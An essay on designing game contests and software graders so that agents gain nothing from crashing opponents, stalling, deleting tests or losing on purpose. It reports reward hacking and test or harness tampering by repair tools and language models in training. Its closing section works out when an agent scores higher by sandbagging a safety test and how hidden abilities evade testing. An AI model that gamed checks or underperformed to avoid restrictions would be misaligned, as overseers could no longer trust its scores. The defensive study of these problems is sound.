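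Forfeits can also reward a player for making its opponents crash. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a 1997 tournament held by an artificial intelligence class at the University of Texas at Austin. The students wrote programs to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board. One entry used a neural network whose output could represent extremely large coordinates. Through simulated evolution, the network came to open with a move very far away, which won a lot of games. The opponents expanded their stored copy of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited.

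A program that stores every square between the origin and a move a million squares away along both axes must store a trillion squares, which takes a terabyte at one byte each. The evolved player wasn't sabotaging itself, but its strategy depended on the same ruling that discourages deliberate crashes.

Running each player in a separate process with its own memory limit stops one player from using up another's memory. Pommerman's organizers did something similar by running each agent in a container, an isolated environment with its own software, and Pommerman's *Getting Started* adds that they examined the code first. Neither measure would have prevented the tic-tac-toe crashes, because the players' own programs requested the memory, and a memory limit would only have made them crash sooner. The tic-tac-toe organizers could instead have required every move to be within, say, ten squares of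 an existing one. This would have ruled out hardly any useful moves, and every entrant would have known how large a board to expect.

### Draws and games that never end

*Specification Gaming Examples* reports that Murphy's program also avoided a loss at hockey in 2014. When it was about to lose, it used a bug to make an opposing player disappear, which forced a draw. The list doesn't explain why the result was a draw instead of a win.

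To see when forcing a draw is worthwhile, suppose a win scores 1, a loss scores 0 and a draw scores d. If a player continues, it wins with probability w, loses with probability l and draws with probability r, so it averages w + dr. Forcing a draw scores d, which is better when

w/(w + l) < d.

The left-hand side is the player's share of the wins among games that somebody wins. If a draw is worth half a win, any player that is more likely to lose than to win should force one. If a draw is worth a third of a win, as in soccer leagues that give three points for a win and one for a draw, a player should force one only when its share is below a third. This makes draws less attractive in close games but doesn't fix the hockey bug, because a player with almost no chance of winning still gains from a draw unless a draw scores the same as a loss.

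Lowering the value of a draw can reward unsound play and collusion. Suppose a player can either accept a draw or try an attack that wins 40% of the time and otherwise loses. On average, the attack scores less than a draw worth half a win but more than a draw worth a third of a win. With draws worth a third, two evenly matched players also score more by taking turns to win than by drawing honestly.

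Many contests stop long games after a fixed number of moves. If unfinished games count as draws, a losing player only has to hold out until the limit. The organizer can score the final position instead, for example by adding up the values of the remaining chess pieces. But then nothing after the last move counts, as with the simulated robot that dived forward just before time ran out. A player can use its last move to capture a defended pawn, worth one point, with its queen, worth nine, because the game ends before the opponent can recapture.

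A chess engine's assessment of the final position would reflect the lost queen. But the organizers then have to choose how large an advantage counts as a win, and weak players might never have converted that advantage if the game had continued.

### Waiting for the others to die in Pommerman

In Pommerman's free-for-all mode, the last player alive wins. The game is a tie if several players are still alive after 800 steps or the last ones die together. Bombs are the only way to kill an opponent or clear a path through the wooden walls. A bomb explodes ten steps after a player lays it and can kill that player too.

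Gao, Kartal and colleagues (2019), in *On Hard Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how often a player dies if it moves at random after laying a bomb. On a typical starting board, the probability was between 38% and 46%, depending on the corner. Even on an empty board it was 16%. In one long corridor, only one of nearly two million possible sequences of moves was safe. A player may need to lay eight bombs to reach an opponent, and with a 40% chance of dying each time, it survives all eight only 1.7% of the time.

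In their training, a win scored 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. A player that never lays a bomb and keeps away from everyone else's can tie for 0. Suppose another player has to lay eight bombs, has a chance x of dying from each, and wins whenever it survives. Its average score is

2(1 − x)^8 − 1.

This is above 0 only if x is below 8.3%. An agent that starts at around 40% therefore has a reason to stop using bombs long before it could become good enough to benefit from them. Resnick and colleagues call this a local optimum and note that an agent needs bombs to destroy its opponents. If a tie also scored −1, giving up bombs would never score higher than trying to win.

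Changing the score for a tie might not be enough, because an agent that hardly ever survives its own bombs has no successes to learn from. Gao and colleagues trained one for five days, over 5,000 rounds of 80 games each, against opponents that never moved, and it never won. When they added a module that ruled out moves leading to certain death, the agent learned to win. It later won about 40% of its games against three copies of SimpleAgent, the organizers' rule-based player.

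Waiting can even win a game if the opponents are careless. In *Solving Pommerman with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an agent facing an opponent that moved at random quickly learned to retreat to a corner and wait until the opponent blew itself up. It learned this faster on larger boards, where the random player was less likely to lay a bomb nearby. Singh, Dhull and colleagues also trained an agent that hid in a corner in *Automated Gaming Pommerman* (2019), but it lost all five of its reported games against SimpleAgents. Five games is a small sample, but the losses show that hiding doesn't guarantee a tie.

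Waiting can also be sensible play. The agent in *Accelerating Training in Pommerman with Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explored most of the board when its opponents couldn't leave their own corners, but stayed closer to its starting corner when they could reach it. An organizer who penalized every passive player would also penalize this agent.

*Skynet* (Gao, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2019) explains that an opponent can block SimpleAgent diagonally so that it gets stuck on its own bomb. An agent that never lays bombs can therefore learn to beat it. The researchers' own agent, also called Skynet, won about 70% of its games against a team of SimpleAgents. The researchers then changed SimpleAgent to lay a bomb only when this was certain to kill an opponent. Skynet's win rate fell to around 10%, and many of the games ended in ties. A ranking based only on games against SimpleAgent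 would partly measure how well each entrant exploits its mistakes.

Ties affected the early competitions too. When four SimpleAgents play each other, each wins about 20% of the time, so about a fifth of the games have no winner. In the first free-for-all contest, which had eight competitors and took place in June 2018, the best agent won 22 of its 35 matches and the runner-up won 8. Several of the others were ties.

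The organizers' rule was to replay a tied game and, if it was tied again, to play with collapsing walls. After a set number of steps, the outer passages turn into solid walls and kill anyone standing there, so a player can't hide in a corner until the end. The organizers used collapsing walls in the 25-participant team competition at the NeurIPS 2018 conference. Skynet came second among the agents that had learned to play, although its developers had trained it only on boards that didn't shrink. A rule like this discourages stalling, but organizers should announce it early enough for entrants to practice with it, or the results will partly measure how well agents cope with an unfamiliar rule.

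Team play creates another problem, because teammates share the result. An agent can hide while its partner kills both opponents, or kill one opponent and then blow itself up, and still receive the full reward if its team wins. In training, Skynet's developers gave a dead agent on the winning team a reward of only 0.5, to encourage survival.

Other developers tried to make their agents less timid. Navocado, the top learning agent in 2018, chose either to lay a bomb or to walk to a particular square, and a separate program worked out the path. *Continual Match Based Training in Pommerman* (Peng, Pang and colleagues, 2018) presented this as a way to avoid the never-bomb strategy. Navocado still kicked its opponents' bombs more readily than its own, perhaps because laying a bomb was so dangerous.

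Caution was hard to remove from Pommerman agents. *Solving Pommerman with Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that two agents using Skynet's safety filter usually tied, probably because the filter made them too careful. The agents in *Know your Enemy* (2023) rarely lost but often tied, mostly because games reached the 800-step limit. Anyone who judged them only by their losses would overestimate how well they could attack.

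### When inactivity is a legal strategy

In some games, such as poker, a player can follow every rule and still do almost nothing. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026) announced a poker benchmark and a tournament for language models. Poker players who run out of time usually have to fold if they are facing a bet. In two-player games, the players normally take turns posting forced bets, called blinds, of half a unit and one unit. A player that folds every hand therefore loses at most 0.75 units per hand on average. If a weak model loses more than that by playing, it would score better by never answering. The blinds at least ensure that an inactive player loses something, and organizers can raise them over time to increase the loss.

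A trading contest may have no such charge. An agent that holds cash finishes with a return of 0%, which can place it well if most of the others lose money. If six agents finish with returns of 12%, 3%, −4%, −9%, −15% and −20%, a seventh that never traded would come third. An agent that is ahead near the end can also sell everything to protect its lead, much as a CAIBench agent can shut down its service in the last few rounds.

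Allowing agents to hold cash makes more sense than requiring a minimum number of trades, since holding cash can be the right decision in a falling market. A minimum would mostly produce pointless trades, because an agent could buy and sell tiny amounts and lose only the fees. Ranking agents by profit divided by volatility, a common way to account for risk, doesn't work for an agent that never trades, because its score is zero divided by zero. Including a cash-only entrant in the rankings would let readers see which agents did better by trading than by staying out.

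## Grading software tasks when the agent can delete or disable things

Graders of software tasks often check only for signs of failure and record a pass if they find none. An agent can then pass by removing whatever would reveal the failure, such as a test, a file of correct answers or the faulty feature itself.

GenProg, a program-repair tool from 2009, supplied many of the early examples. It makes small random changes to a faulty program, runs the tests on each variant, and breeds new variants from those that pass the most tests. *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (2013), by Weimer, one of GenProg's creators, describes how MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a buggy sorting program. The tests checked only that the output was sorted. GenProg's repaired program passed by always returning an empty list, which has no numbers in the wrong order. The testers could have prevented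 this by also checking that the output contained the same numbers as the input.

The formula that turns test results into a score can have the same flaw. In the earlier example, an agent's honest attempt at the project passes 18 of 20 tests.

| Scoring rule | Honest attempt | Agent deletes the two failing tests | Program ends before any test reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes divided by tests that ran | 90% | 100% | 0 ÷ 0 |
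| 100%, minus 5 points per reported failure | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 points for each of the 20 listed tests that reports a pass | 90% | 90% | 0% |

Under the first rule, the score for an early exit depends on how the grader's code handles zero divided by zero. The second rule rewards both deleting tests and exiting early. Under the third, the agent gains nothing by removing or silencing tests.

### Deleting what the output is compared with

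In another GenProg experiment, the tests compared a program's output file with a file of trusted output. According to Weimer, the repair deleted the trusted file and printed nothing. Lehman and colleagues, evidently describing the same experiment, report that many perfect scores suddenly appeared, and that the researchers looked at the winning programs and found them clearly broken. One variant had deleted the target files, and the test function then gave a perfect score to that variant and all its peers.

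The two accounts suggest slightly different bugs. If the grader treated a missing reference file as an empty one, only a program that printed nothing would match it. If it gave full marks whenever the file was missing, any output would pass, which fits the perfect scores for the peers. In both cases, the grader should have stopped with an error when the file was missing. The variants also shared their files, so one run corrupted the scores of all the others.

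### Ending the program before the tests run

When a program ends, it gives the operating system a number called its exit status, and by convention zero means success. If a grader relies on that number alone, a program that stops early and reports success looks the same as one that passed every test. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists stopping early with a status of zero among the known ways for coding agents to earn reward without doing the task, along with changing or deleting tests and writing code that recognizes the test inputs.

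When Weimer's team connected GenProg to the tests for the PHP programming language, two layers of the test software interpreted the exit status differently. GenProg produced a repair that always crashed, and the grader recorded the crash as a pass. On Unix systems, one part of the exit status holds the program's own exit code, and another part identifies the signal that killed it. The first part is zero after a crash of this kind, so code that read only that part would explain the result.

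Other GenProg programs slept forever. The researchers had set a limit on processor time to catch infinite loops, but a sleeping program uses none. A limit on elapsed time catches these programs, provided that running out of time counts as a failure.

### How often models in training tamper with tests

In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train language models to repair software. Before the team added defenses, the agents edited test files at rates between 2.4% and 19.4%. Some of these edits may have been legitimate, since human developers often update tests when they fix a bug.

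Alibaba's Qwen Team reviewed the actions of one of its models on training tasks in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). The model tampered with tests in 3.69% of runs and with the harness, the software that runs the tests and reports the results, in 8.25%. These runs passed less often than average:

| Runs | Passed |
|---|---|
| All runs | 60.0% |
| Tampered with tests | 47.3% |
| Tampered with the harness | 41.5% |

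The team took the low pass rates as a sign that its earlier hardening of the environments had made tampering less useful. That may be right, but the rates could also be low because an agent has more reason to tamper when it can't solve a task. If the model tampered with the harness mainly on tasks it would otherwise have solved 20% of the time, a pass rate of 41.5% would mean tampering had roughly doubled its chances. Comparing runs of the same task with and without tampering would help separate the two explanations.

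### Removing the feature that contains the bug

A repair tool can also remove the feature that fails. One of GenProg's first subjects was nullhttpd, a small web server with a security hole in its code for POST requests, which browsers use to send data. The researchers supplied five tests of ordinary functions, such as fetching a page, and one demonstration of the bug. GenProg removed POST altogether. When the researchers added a sixth test, GenProg produced a good repair. Weimer compared automated repair to a child who is told to get into the bathtub and doesn't wash because nobody mentioned washing.

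Automated repair tools owed much of their success to deletion. *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?* (2019) summarizes a study by Qi and colleagues of GenProg and two similar tools. Most of the patches that passed the tests, including all the correct ones, amounted to a single change that deleted functionality. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that can only delete, and it produced at least as many correct patches as the other three. Kali can serve as a baseline for program repair, as the do-nothing entrant does for a hacking contest. If a sophisticated tool can't beat Kali, its score is weak evidence that it can write repairs.

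Some deletions are correct, though. Zhang and colleagues mention that some vulnerabilities in the AI Cyber Challenge were planted back doors, and the proper fix was to delete them. *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair* (2020) says that a removal that doesn't match the human fix can still be useful to a developer. A grader that rejected every patch that removes code would therefore reject some good work.

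### Stopping the crash by breaking the program

Security repair is especially prone to this problem because the usual test only checks that a failure no longer occurs. Researchers find many flaws by fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of generated inputs until one makes it crash. They keep that input as proof of the flaw, and a patch passes if the input no longer crashes the program, even if the patch makes the program refuse all input of that type.

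Meta's *Introducing AutoPatchBench* (2025) presents a benchmark for repairing flaws that fuzzing has found in C and C++ programs. A passage quoted in Hasnain's repost describes models "cheating" by changing or removing code so that the crash no longer occurs, without fixing its cause. The benchmark therefore supplements the original crash test by fuzzing the patched program again and using white-box differential testing. This method runs two versions of a program on the same inputs and looks for differences, and it can also examine what happens inside the program.

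Such checks can greatly change the results. noze's *Model-generated patches* discusses a study of two models and six vulnerabilities in which 26.0% of the patches fixed the flaw without changing the program's behavior, and 20.1% fixed it but changed the behavior. A grader that only repeated the attack would count about 46% of the patches as successes, even though more than two-fifths of those changed the program's behavior. The sample is small, and noze expects the 26% figure to change with newer models.

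*Why LLMs Fail* (2026) found almost no such trade-off. It reports that 79 patches (24.8%) were fully correct, which implies a total of about 320. Each patch scored either 0 or 1 for security, and the average was 0.251, so about 80 patches must have stopped the attack. Nearly all of those also passed every functional test. The models mostly kept the program working but failed to fix the flaw. However, the existing tests may have missed some damage, because a program's tests may never run the code that a patch changes (*DeepDiff*, 2026).

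Zhang and colleagues gave two repair agents the vulnerabilities from the AI Cyber Challenge final, each with an input that triggered it. They kept the patches that built, stopped the crash and passed the functional tests, then had experts read them. The experts judged 20 of Claude Code's 53 remaining patches to be wrong (37.7%), and 26 of the 57 from a simpler agent called MultiRetrieval (45.6%).

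These errors varied, so the figures don't measure sabotage alone. Some patches fixed only one route to the crash. Others damaged the program. One produced the wrong colors at the edges of images, and another rewrote links inside an archive when it should only have checked them. For programs stuck in an infinite loop, a common mistake was to cap the number of repetitions, which stops the loop without fixing its cause and may cut off legitimate long inputs.

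### How the AI Cyber Challenge scored patches

The AI Cyber Challenge required a patch to leave the program working. Under the rules for the final, published in June 2025, a patch earned points only if it stopped every known crashing input for at least one vulnerability and passed all the functional tests. A successful patch was worth 6 points at the start, falling steadily to 3 by the deadline. The earlier Cyber Grand Challenge scored availability in a similar way but gave partial credit.

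The organizers then multiplied a team's total for each challenge by an accuracy factor,

1 − (1 − r)^4,

where r is the share of its counted submissions that were accurate. At 90% accuracy the loss is negligible, but at 10% it is 66%. Two finalists lost far more than the rest. Theori lost 16.3 points, which dropped it from second place to third, 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits. Fuzzing Brain lost 13.5, and nobody else lost more than 1.1. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the two teams' inaccuracy to bursts of invalid submissions on a few challenges.

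A patch that failed to stop any known vulnerability counted as inaccurate, but one that built and then failed the functional tests did not. The organizers explained that developers normally revise a patch after seeing test results, and that teams might be unable to run the functional tests themselves. The exemption is reasonable, but it slightly favors patches that remove too much. Suppose a team's only accurate submission on a challenge is a proof worth 2 points, and it then submits one bad patch. If the patch leaves the crash in place, r falls to one half and the team keeps 1.875 points. If the patch stops the crash by breaking a tested function, the team keeps both points. If the functional tests don't detect the damage, the team gains up to 6 more points.

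The factor also can't deter a team with no points on a challenge, because it multiplies what the team has earned there. If that team submits ten guesses and one works, the team keeps about a third of the patch's value, or up to 2.1 points.

The organizers' rules also ban "Superman defenses", unrealistic patches that hide a problem. The rules give the example of a double-free bug, in which a program releases the same memory twice. Removing every instruction that releases memory would prevent the bug, but the program would use more and more memory until it ran out. *PatchIsland* (2026) reports that the organizers also checked submitted patches by hand after the competition. Manual review can catch damage that the functional tests miss, but it is slow. Zhang and colleagues spent about one person-week reviewing each agent's patches for their own experiment.

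### Requiring positive evidence of completion

The most basic fix is to give points only for evidence that the program did something correctly. Weimer suggested checking whether an empty program, an infinite loop, or a program that always crashes can pass each test. An empty program passes any test that only requires the program to finish within ten seconds or to avoid a certain error message. These three programs are the software equivalents of the simple contest entrants, and a designer can run them through a grader in minutes.

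The grader also needs a fixed list of the tests that must report a pass. *Coding or Cheating?* describes the usual way to build one for tasks based on real software projects. Designers restore the project to its state before a known bug fix and choose tests that fail there but pass after the fix. They should add tests that pass both before and after, to detect damage to other features. GenProg's developers ran a similar check before each repair, confirming that the original program compiled, passed the ordinary tests and failed the ones for the bug. Weimer said this check caught a large share of their early problems in reproducing results.

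A fixed list of required tests can reject legitimate work. If the task is to remove an outdated login page, the agent should also delete that page's tests. Building the list from a correct solution avoids this problem, but an agent that merges or renames tests may still lose points unless the grader supplies its own copies. The list also doesn't help if the agent can write the test report, so a separate process outside the agent's control should record the results.

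### Keeping tests and references out of reach

Making the reference files read-only stops agents from deleting the correct answers. Hiding the files also stops them from copying the answers. Du and colleagues withhold the tests until grading begins and undo any edits the agent made to the test files.

Neither measure would have helped with the sorting program, because its tests remained intact and accepted an empty list. Undoing edits can also discard good work, such as new tests the agent was asked to write or an expected output it was asked to update after an intentional change. The grader can run the agent's tests separately and check, for example, whether they detect a bug that the designer has put back into the program.

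### Grading a clean copy

A more thorough approach is to apply the agent's source code changes to a fresh copy of the project and run the tests there. This undoes other damage, such as missing files, altered tools and stopped background programs. It would also have prevented one GenProg variant from changing other variants' scores.

The clean copy still runs the agent's code, which can end the program early or lack a feature. The copy may also be missing things the agent legitimately set up elsewhere, such as an extra software library or a converted database. The task description should therefore list the files and settings the grader will keep.

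A fresh environment can have its own faults. Du and colleagues found that in 2.5% of cases the grader itself applied the reference fix, so the result didn't depend on the agent's work. Submitting an unchanged project would reveal this fault, because the project should fail but would pass.

Agents can also pass by finding the published fix, and grading the finished code in a clean copy won't reveal this. In the Qwen Team's review, runs that retrieved a solution passed 72% of the time, well above the average. Retrieving a solution inflates the same score, though it isn't self-sabotage.

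### Running hidden functional tests

A web server with POST removed still passes every test that doesn't use POST. To catch this, the grader needs tests of the features near the bug, and the agent shouldn't see them while it works. Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) explain that if researchers judge a repair by the same tests the tool used to create it, they can't distinguish a correct patch from one that passes those tests but breaks other features.

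Differential testing can cover more inputs, since nobody has to write down the correct answer for each one. The grader runs the old and new versions of the program on many ordinary inputs and flags any differences. Someone still has to decide which differences are acceptable, because a good repair may change an error message or reject an input that the old program wrongly accepted.

Strict tests also reject valid solutions. A May 2026 correction to *CVE-Bench*, posted by logickkk12, reports that five of its security tests had rejected alternative fixes that did address the vulnerability. Correcting the tests raised each model's solve rate by 3 to 7 percentage points and left the ranking unchanged. *The Verification Horizon* describes tests that check something unrelated to the task or require the solution to reproduce a typo from the original code. Tasks with such tests were much more common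 among those the model never solved, so some tasks that appear difficult may just have bad tests.

Comparing a patch's text with the developer's fix is stricter still. *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair* cites a finding that 25.4% of correct machine-made patches differed in syntax from the human version. Before using a grader, a designer should test it on several correct solutions written by people who haven't seen the tests. If it rejects one, the tests probably require a detail that isn't in the task description.

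### Treating grader errors as failures

Sometimes the grader produces no result because it crashed, ran out of memory or lost contact with the program, and the agent may have caused the failure. Some GenProg programs allocated memory endlessly until the operating system started killing processes at random, including GenProg.

Excluding runs in which the grader crashes rewards an agent for crashing it. Suppose an agent solves 50 of 100 tasks and crashes the grader on 20 of the others. If the evaluator drops those 20, the agent's success rate rises from 50% to 62.5%. Counting them as failures removes the gain but, like scoring every disconnection as a loss, also penalizes honest agents for faulty equipment.

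Du and colleagues make some allowance for this by reporting an incomplete build of the project as a setup failure instead of giving it zero reward, and by excluding runs with execution failures from training. Unfinished runs still count. Excluding a crashed run doesn't directly reward the crash, but an agent that can trigger one avoids the penalty for a failed attempt.

When a run fails, the grader can often tell whether the agent or the equipment is at fault by running a known correct solution under the same conditions. If that solution also fails, the equipment is probably at fault and the agent should get another run. If it passes, the agent's run counts as a failure. An honest attempt that needs more memory than the known solution would still fail, so the task description should state the memory and time limits.

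## Preventing deliberate losses that pay off later or help a partner

Most of the self-sabotage described so far benefits the agent in the episode or match where it happens. Even if organizers score every match correctly, the way they combine the results can reward a deliberate loss that benefits the agent later or helps another entrant.

### An own goal in the Caribbean Cup

In 1994, Barbados played Grenada in the last match of a preliminary group in the Shell Caribbean Cup, a football tournament. Barbados had to win by at least two goals to advance, while Grenada would advance even if it lost by one. According to *Winning by Losing* (Dagaev and Sonin, 2013), Barbados led 2–0 until Grenada scored in the 83rd minute. Barbados then had a few minutes to score a third goal. However, a drawn match went to 30 minutes of extra time, in which the first goal ended the game and counted double, so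 Barbados could also get its two-goal win by drawing and then scoring first. It put the ball into its own net to make the score 2–2.

Grenada would now advance with either a 3–2 win or a 3–2 loss, so it needed a goal in either net. Its players tried to score an own goal too, and the Barbados players split up to defend both nets. The match went to extra time, where Barbados scored and advanced.

Suppose Barbados had a 10% chance of scoring again in normal time and a 40% chance of scoring first in extra time. The own goal improves its chances if Barbados is more than 25% likely to keep the score level until normal time ends. If the goal in extra time had counted as one goal instead of two, Barbados could have won by only one goal, and the own goal would have been useless.

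An organizer can delete an odd rule like the double goal. Deliberate losses are harder to prevent when they result from a combination of ordinary rules.

### Losing a match to qualify

Suppose teams A, B, C and D play two round-robin tournaments, in which every team meets every other team once. A win is worth 3 points and a draw 1. The winner of each tournament advances to a final stage. If one team wins both, the runner-up of Tournament 1 also advances.

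A has won Tournament 1, with B second. In Tournament 2, C has finished its matches with 6 points, D has finished with 4, A has 4 and B has none. Only the match between A and B remains.

| Last match | Final points in Tournament 2 | Teams that qualify |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | A 7, C 6, D 4, B 0 | A and B |
| Draw | C 6, A 5, D 4, B 1 | A and C |
| B beats A | C 6, A 4, D 4, B 3 | A and C |

B can't win Tournament 2, so it qualifies only by losing. Its loss can help A win Tournament 2, which frees a place for the runner-up of Tournament 1.

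Moving the spare place to the runner-up of Tournament 2 doesn't solve the problem, because a team in second place there could then gain by losing to the leader in Tournament 1. Dagaev and Sonin proved that no rule for passing on spare places can rule out such cases when all of these conditions hold:

- The same teams, at least four of them, play in two or more round-robin tournaments.
- Each tournament awards at least one place in the next stage, and there are fewer places than teams.
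- A team with a better record of wins and draws always ranks higher.
- A team can use only one place, and any spare place goes to the next team down in one of the tables.

The theorem shows that a deliberate loss can help a competitor under such a system, but not how often it will. In Dagaev and Sonin's example from the Russian league in 2012, Lokomotiv Moscow would have had to lose its last match to qualify for a European competition, but only if several other matches went a certain way, and one of them didn't. An organizer who runs hundreds of automated matches has more chances to encounter an unlikely case, and can search for one by checking every possible combination of results in the last round.

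The conditions also suggest ways to remove the incentive to lose. The organizer can combine the results of both tournaments in a single table, since losing never improves a team's rank in one round robin with sensible scoring, but then Tournament 2 no longer has its own qualifying winner. The organizer can also leave the spare place empty and have one fewer entrant in the final stage. If the prizes are sums of money, A can keep both, and there is no spare prize to pass on. In the published version of the paper, Dagaev and Sonin (2018) therefore limit their result to prizes that don't accumulate.

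### Filling a spare place from the right table

European football clubs usually qualify for international competitions through a national league or a knockout cup. With one league and one cup, a club provably never gains from a deliberate loss if every spare place goes to the next team in the league. Nearly all European countries instead gave some spare places to the losing cup finalist. That club could gain by losing a league match to the cup winner, because the loss could help the winner qualify through the league and free its cup place. *World Cup football and game theory* (Dagaev and Sonin, 2013) reports that in September 2013, six months after the first version of the proof came out, the European football association, UEFA, announced that losing finalists would no longer receive these places from 2015.

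A later reform brought the problem back. *Misaligned incentives in sports* (Csató and Ilyin, 2024) examines the rules for entering the 2024/25 Champions League, UEFA's main club competition. The top four German clubs qualified directly, and Germany had earned a fifth qualifying place through its clubs' good results the year before. The winner of the previous Champions League also qualified. If that winner finished fifth in Germany, the extra place passed to the club in sixth. If it finished fourth, the place it freed went to the champion of another country.

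Csató and Ilyin built a hypothetical case from a season in which Borussia Dortmund reached the Champions League final. They changed the result of one of Dortmund's earlier league matches, so that with one match left Dortmund was fifth in the German table, a point behind RB Leipzig. Eintracht Frankfurt was certain to finish sixth and had to play Leipzig. Losing would keep Leipzig fourth and Dortmund fifth, and Frankfurt would then qualify for the Champions League if Dortmund won the final. Frankfurt could not qualify if Dortmund finished fourth. In reality, Dortmund was already certain to finish fifth, so Frankfurt had nothing to gain by losing.

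Csató and Ilyin propose two fixes. UEFA could award the extra national place first and deal with the title holder afterward. The sixth club would then never benefit, and the freed place would always go abroad. Alternatively, UEFA could admit the title holder and the five best other clubs in the German league. Frankfurt would then qualify whenever Dortmund won the final, whether Dortmund finished fourth or fifth. This second rule is easier to explain, but it takes a place from the champion of a smaller league and gives it to a country that already has five.

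An AI contest that reserves a place, such as one for last year's winner, can do the equivalent by admitting that entrant first and then filling the remaining places in order from a single ranking.

### Losing to meet an easier opponent

Many tournaments begin with small round-robin groups and send the top two from each into a knockout stage. An entrant that has already qualified may face an easier opponent if it finishes second. If it would have a 30% chance of winning its next match as group winner and a 60% chance as runner-up, dropping to second by losing its last group match doubles its chance of reaching the following round. Officials disqualified four badminton pairs at the 2012 London Olympics for trying to lose in this situation.

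Pauly (2014), in *Can strategizing in round-robin subtournaments be avoided?*, proved that, under some reasonable constraints, no tournament in which the top two in each group advance can rule out deliberate losses. According to a summary in *Condorcet-Consistent and Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules* (2016), the problem is in the group stage, and no change to the second stage can fix it.

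Changing the knockout stage isn't enough to prevent deliberate losses. A random draw removes the advantage of finishing second, but an entrant that is sure to advance can still influence who advances with it. If a strong rival and a weak one are competing for the other place, the entrant may be able to eliminate the strong one by losing to the weak one.

The group stage is safe from deliberate losses if only the winner advances, because an entrant that gives up first place is eliminated and can't choose its later opponents. *How to design a multi-stage tournament when some results are carried over?* (2017) cites a proof by Vong that this condition is necessary and sufficient to prevent such losses in general multi-stage tournaments.

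But this rule eliminates good entrants that draw a difficult group. If eight entrants are split at random into two groups of four, the best two land in the same group 43% of the time. The second-best entrant then goes out early even if the better player wins every match. With four groups of four, the chance falls to 20%. An organizer who wants an accurate ranking of all the entrants, as most evaluators do, can avoid the trade-off by running a single round robin with no knockout stage. With 16 entrants, that takes 120 matches, compared with 27 for four groups and a knockout between their winners.

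### Results that don't count

Leaving some results out of a ranking can also make a loss worthwhile. In the European qualifiers for the 2014 World Cup, eight groups had six teams and one had five. The organizers compared the second-placed teams from all nine groups but ignored their results against sixth-placed teams. Dagaev and Sonin describe how this could reward a defeat.

Suppose a team is certain to finish second. It has drawn both of its matches with the team in fifth, for 2 points, and won its first match against the team in sixth, for 3. If it also wins the return match, the other team stays sixth and the 6 points from the two wins don't count. If it loses, the other team may climb to fifth. The 3 points from the first match then count instead of the 2 from the draws, leaving the second-placed team a point better off.

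An evaluator who drops each agent's results against the weakest entrant, or on the task that the fewest agents solved, also creates an opportunity to gain by losing deliberately whenever an agent can influence which results are dropped. Averaging all results per match avoids this problem but gives an advantage to an agent whose group contains an unusually weak entrant. Deciding before the contest which results to exclude also works, but the evaluator can't know in advance which ones will be uninformative.

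### Organisms that played dead

Self-sabotage can also help an agent when good results are penalized. Lehman and colleagues describe how Charles Ofria encountered this in an experiment on digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves with random changes. The organisms could run faster, and so replicate faster, by performing certain tasks. Ofria wanted to study how they become robust to harmful mutations when the mutation rate is high, so he tried to stop them from getting faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

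Replication rates stayed level at first and then rose. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they recognized those inputs, so they passed the test by appearing dead and replicated quickly everywhere else.

He then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal environment, so the organisms could no longer tell the two apart. This helped, but replication rates still rose. The organisms now performed the beneficial tasks at random, only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of surviving the test, and about half of the survivors would then perform it in the normal environment and replicate faster.

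Chance helped the mutants because each had to pass the test only once, while its descendants could benefit for many generations. Suppose a hidden ability raises the average number of copies per generation by 10%, and half of the mutants that carry it fail the test. After eight generations, each original mutant has an expected 0.5 × 1.1⁸, or about 1.07, times as many descendants as an ordinary organism, and the advantage keeps growing. Testing each mutant five times would let only 3% through, but an organism that performed the task a tenth of the time would still pass all five tests 59% of the time.

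Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent during the experiment and deleting any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors. An organism could no longer gain by behaving differently in a test, because he was measuring the behavior he wanted to prevent. This kind of monitoring has to run continuously, and it detects a hidden ability only when an organism uses it.

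### Tests that reward a low score

The kind of rule that rewarded Ofria's organisms for failing can also reward a sandbagging agent, although the organisms didn't fail on purpose. A safety test may lead to restrictions on any agent that scores above a threshold, or to retraining that removes the skill the test detected. Either way, an agent benefits from a low score if its later results depend on keeping its tools and skills.

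For example, suppose an agent can solve 80 of the 100 tasks in a test. The operator cuts off network access for any agent that solves more than 50, and losing access would reduce the number of later tasks this agent completes from 60 to 20. If its overall score counts every task equally, the agent earns 80 + 20 = 100 with an honest attempt and 50 + 60 = 110 if it stops at 50.

The restriction takes away 40 later tasks, so sandbagging raises the total score of any agent that has to fail fewer than 40 test tasks to stay under the threshold. An agent that can solve 55 test tasks has to fail only 5, while one that can solve 95 would have to fail 45 and scores higher by being honest. The incentive is therefore strongest just above the threshold, where an evaluator most needs an accurate score. The few deliberate failures needed there also look like ordinary mistakes.

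The designer can have the training code treat the test and the later assignments as separate episodes, so that reward from the assignments can't reinforce failure in the test. But then the agent also doesn't learn to prepare for later work, which may be a skill the designer wants. Separating the episodes also doesn't help with an agent that reads about the threshold and works out that a low score would make its assignment easier. Keeping the threshold secret makes that calculation harder, but Ofria's second attempt shows that an agent can still partly conceal what it can do when the tester's own concealment is incomplete.

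The operator can also restrict agents from the start and lift the restrictions only when there is evidence other than a low score that this is safe. An agent then gains nothing by failing the test. But agents that really are weak stay restricted unnecessarily, and someone has to decide what other evidence to accept. Alternatively, the operator can grant access after a low score and keep measuring, as Ofria did, then restrict any agent that later solves the kind of tasks it failed in the test. This avoids restricting weak agents, but it reveals an ability only after the agent has used it, which may be too late if the ability is dangerous.

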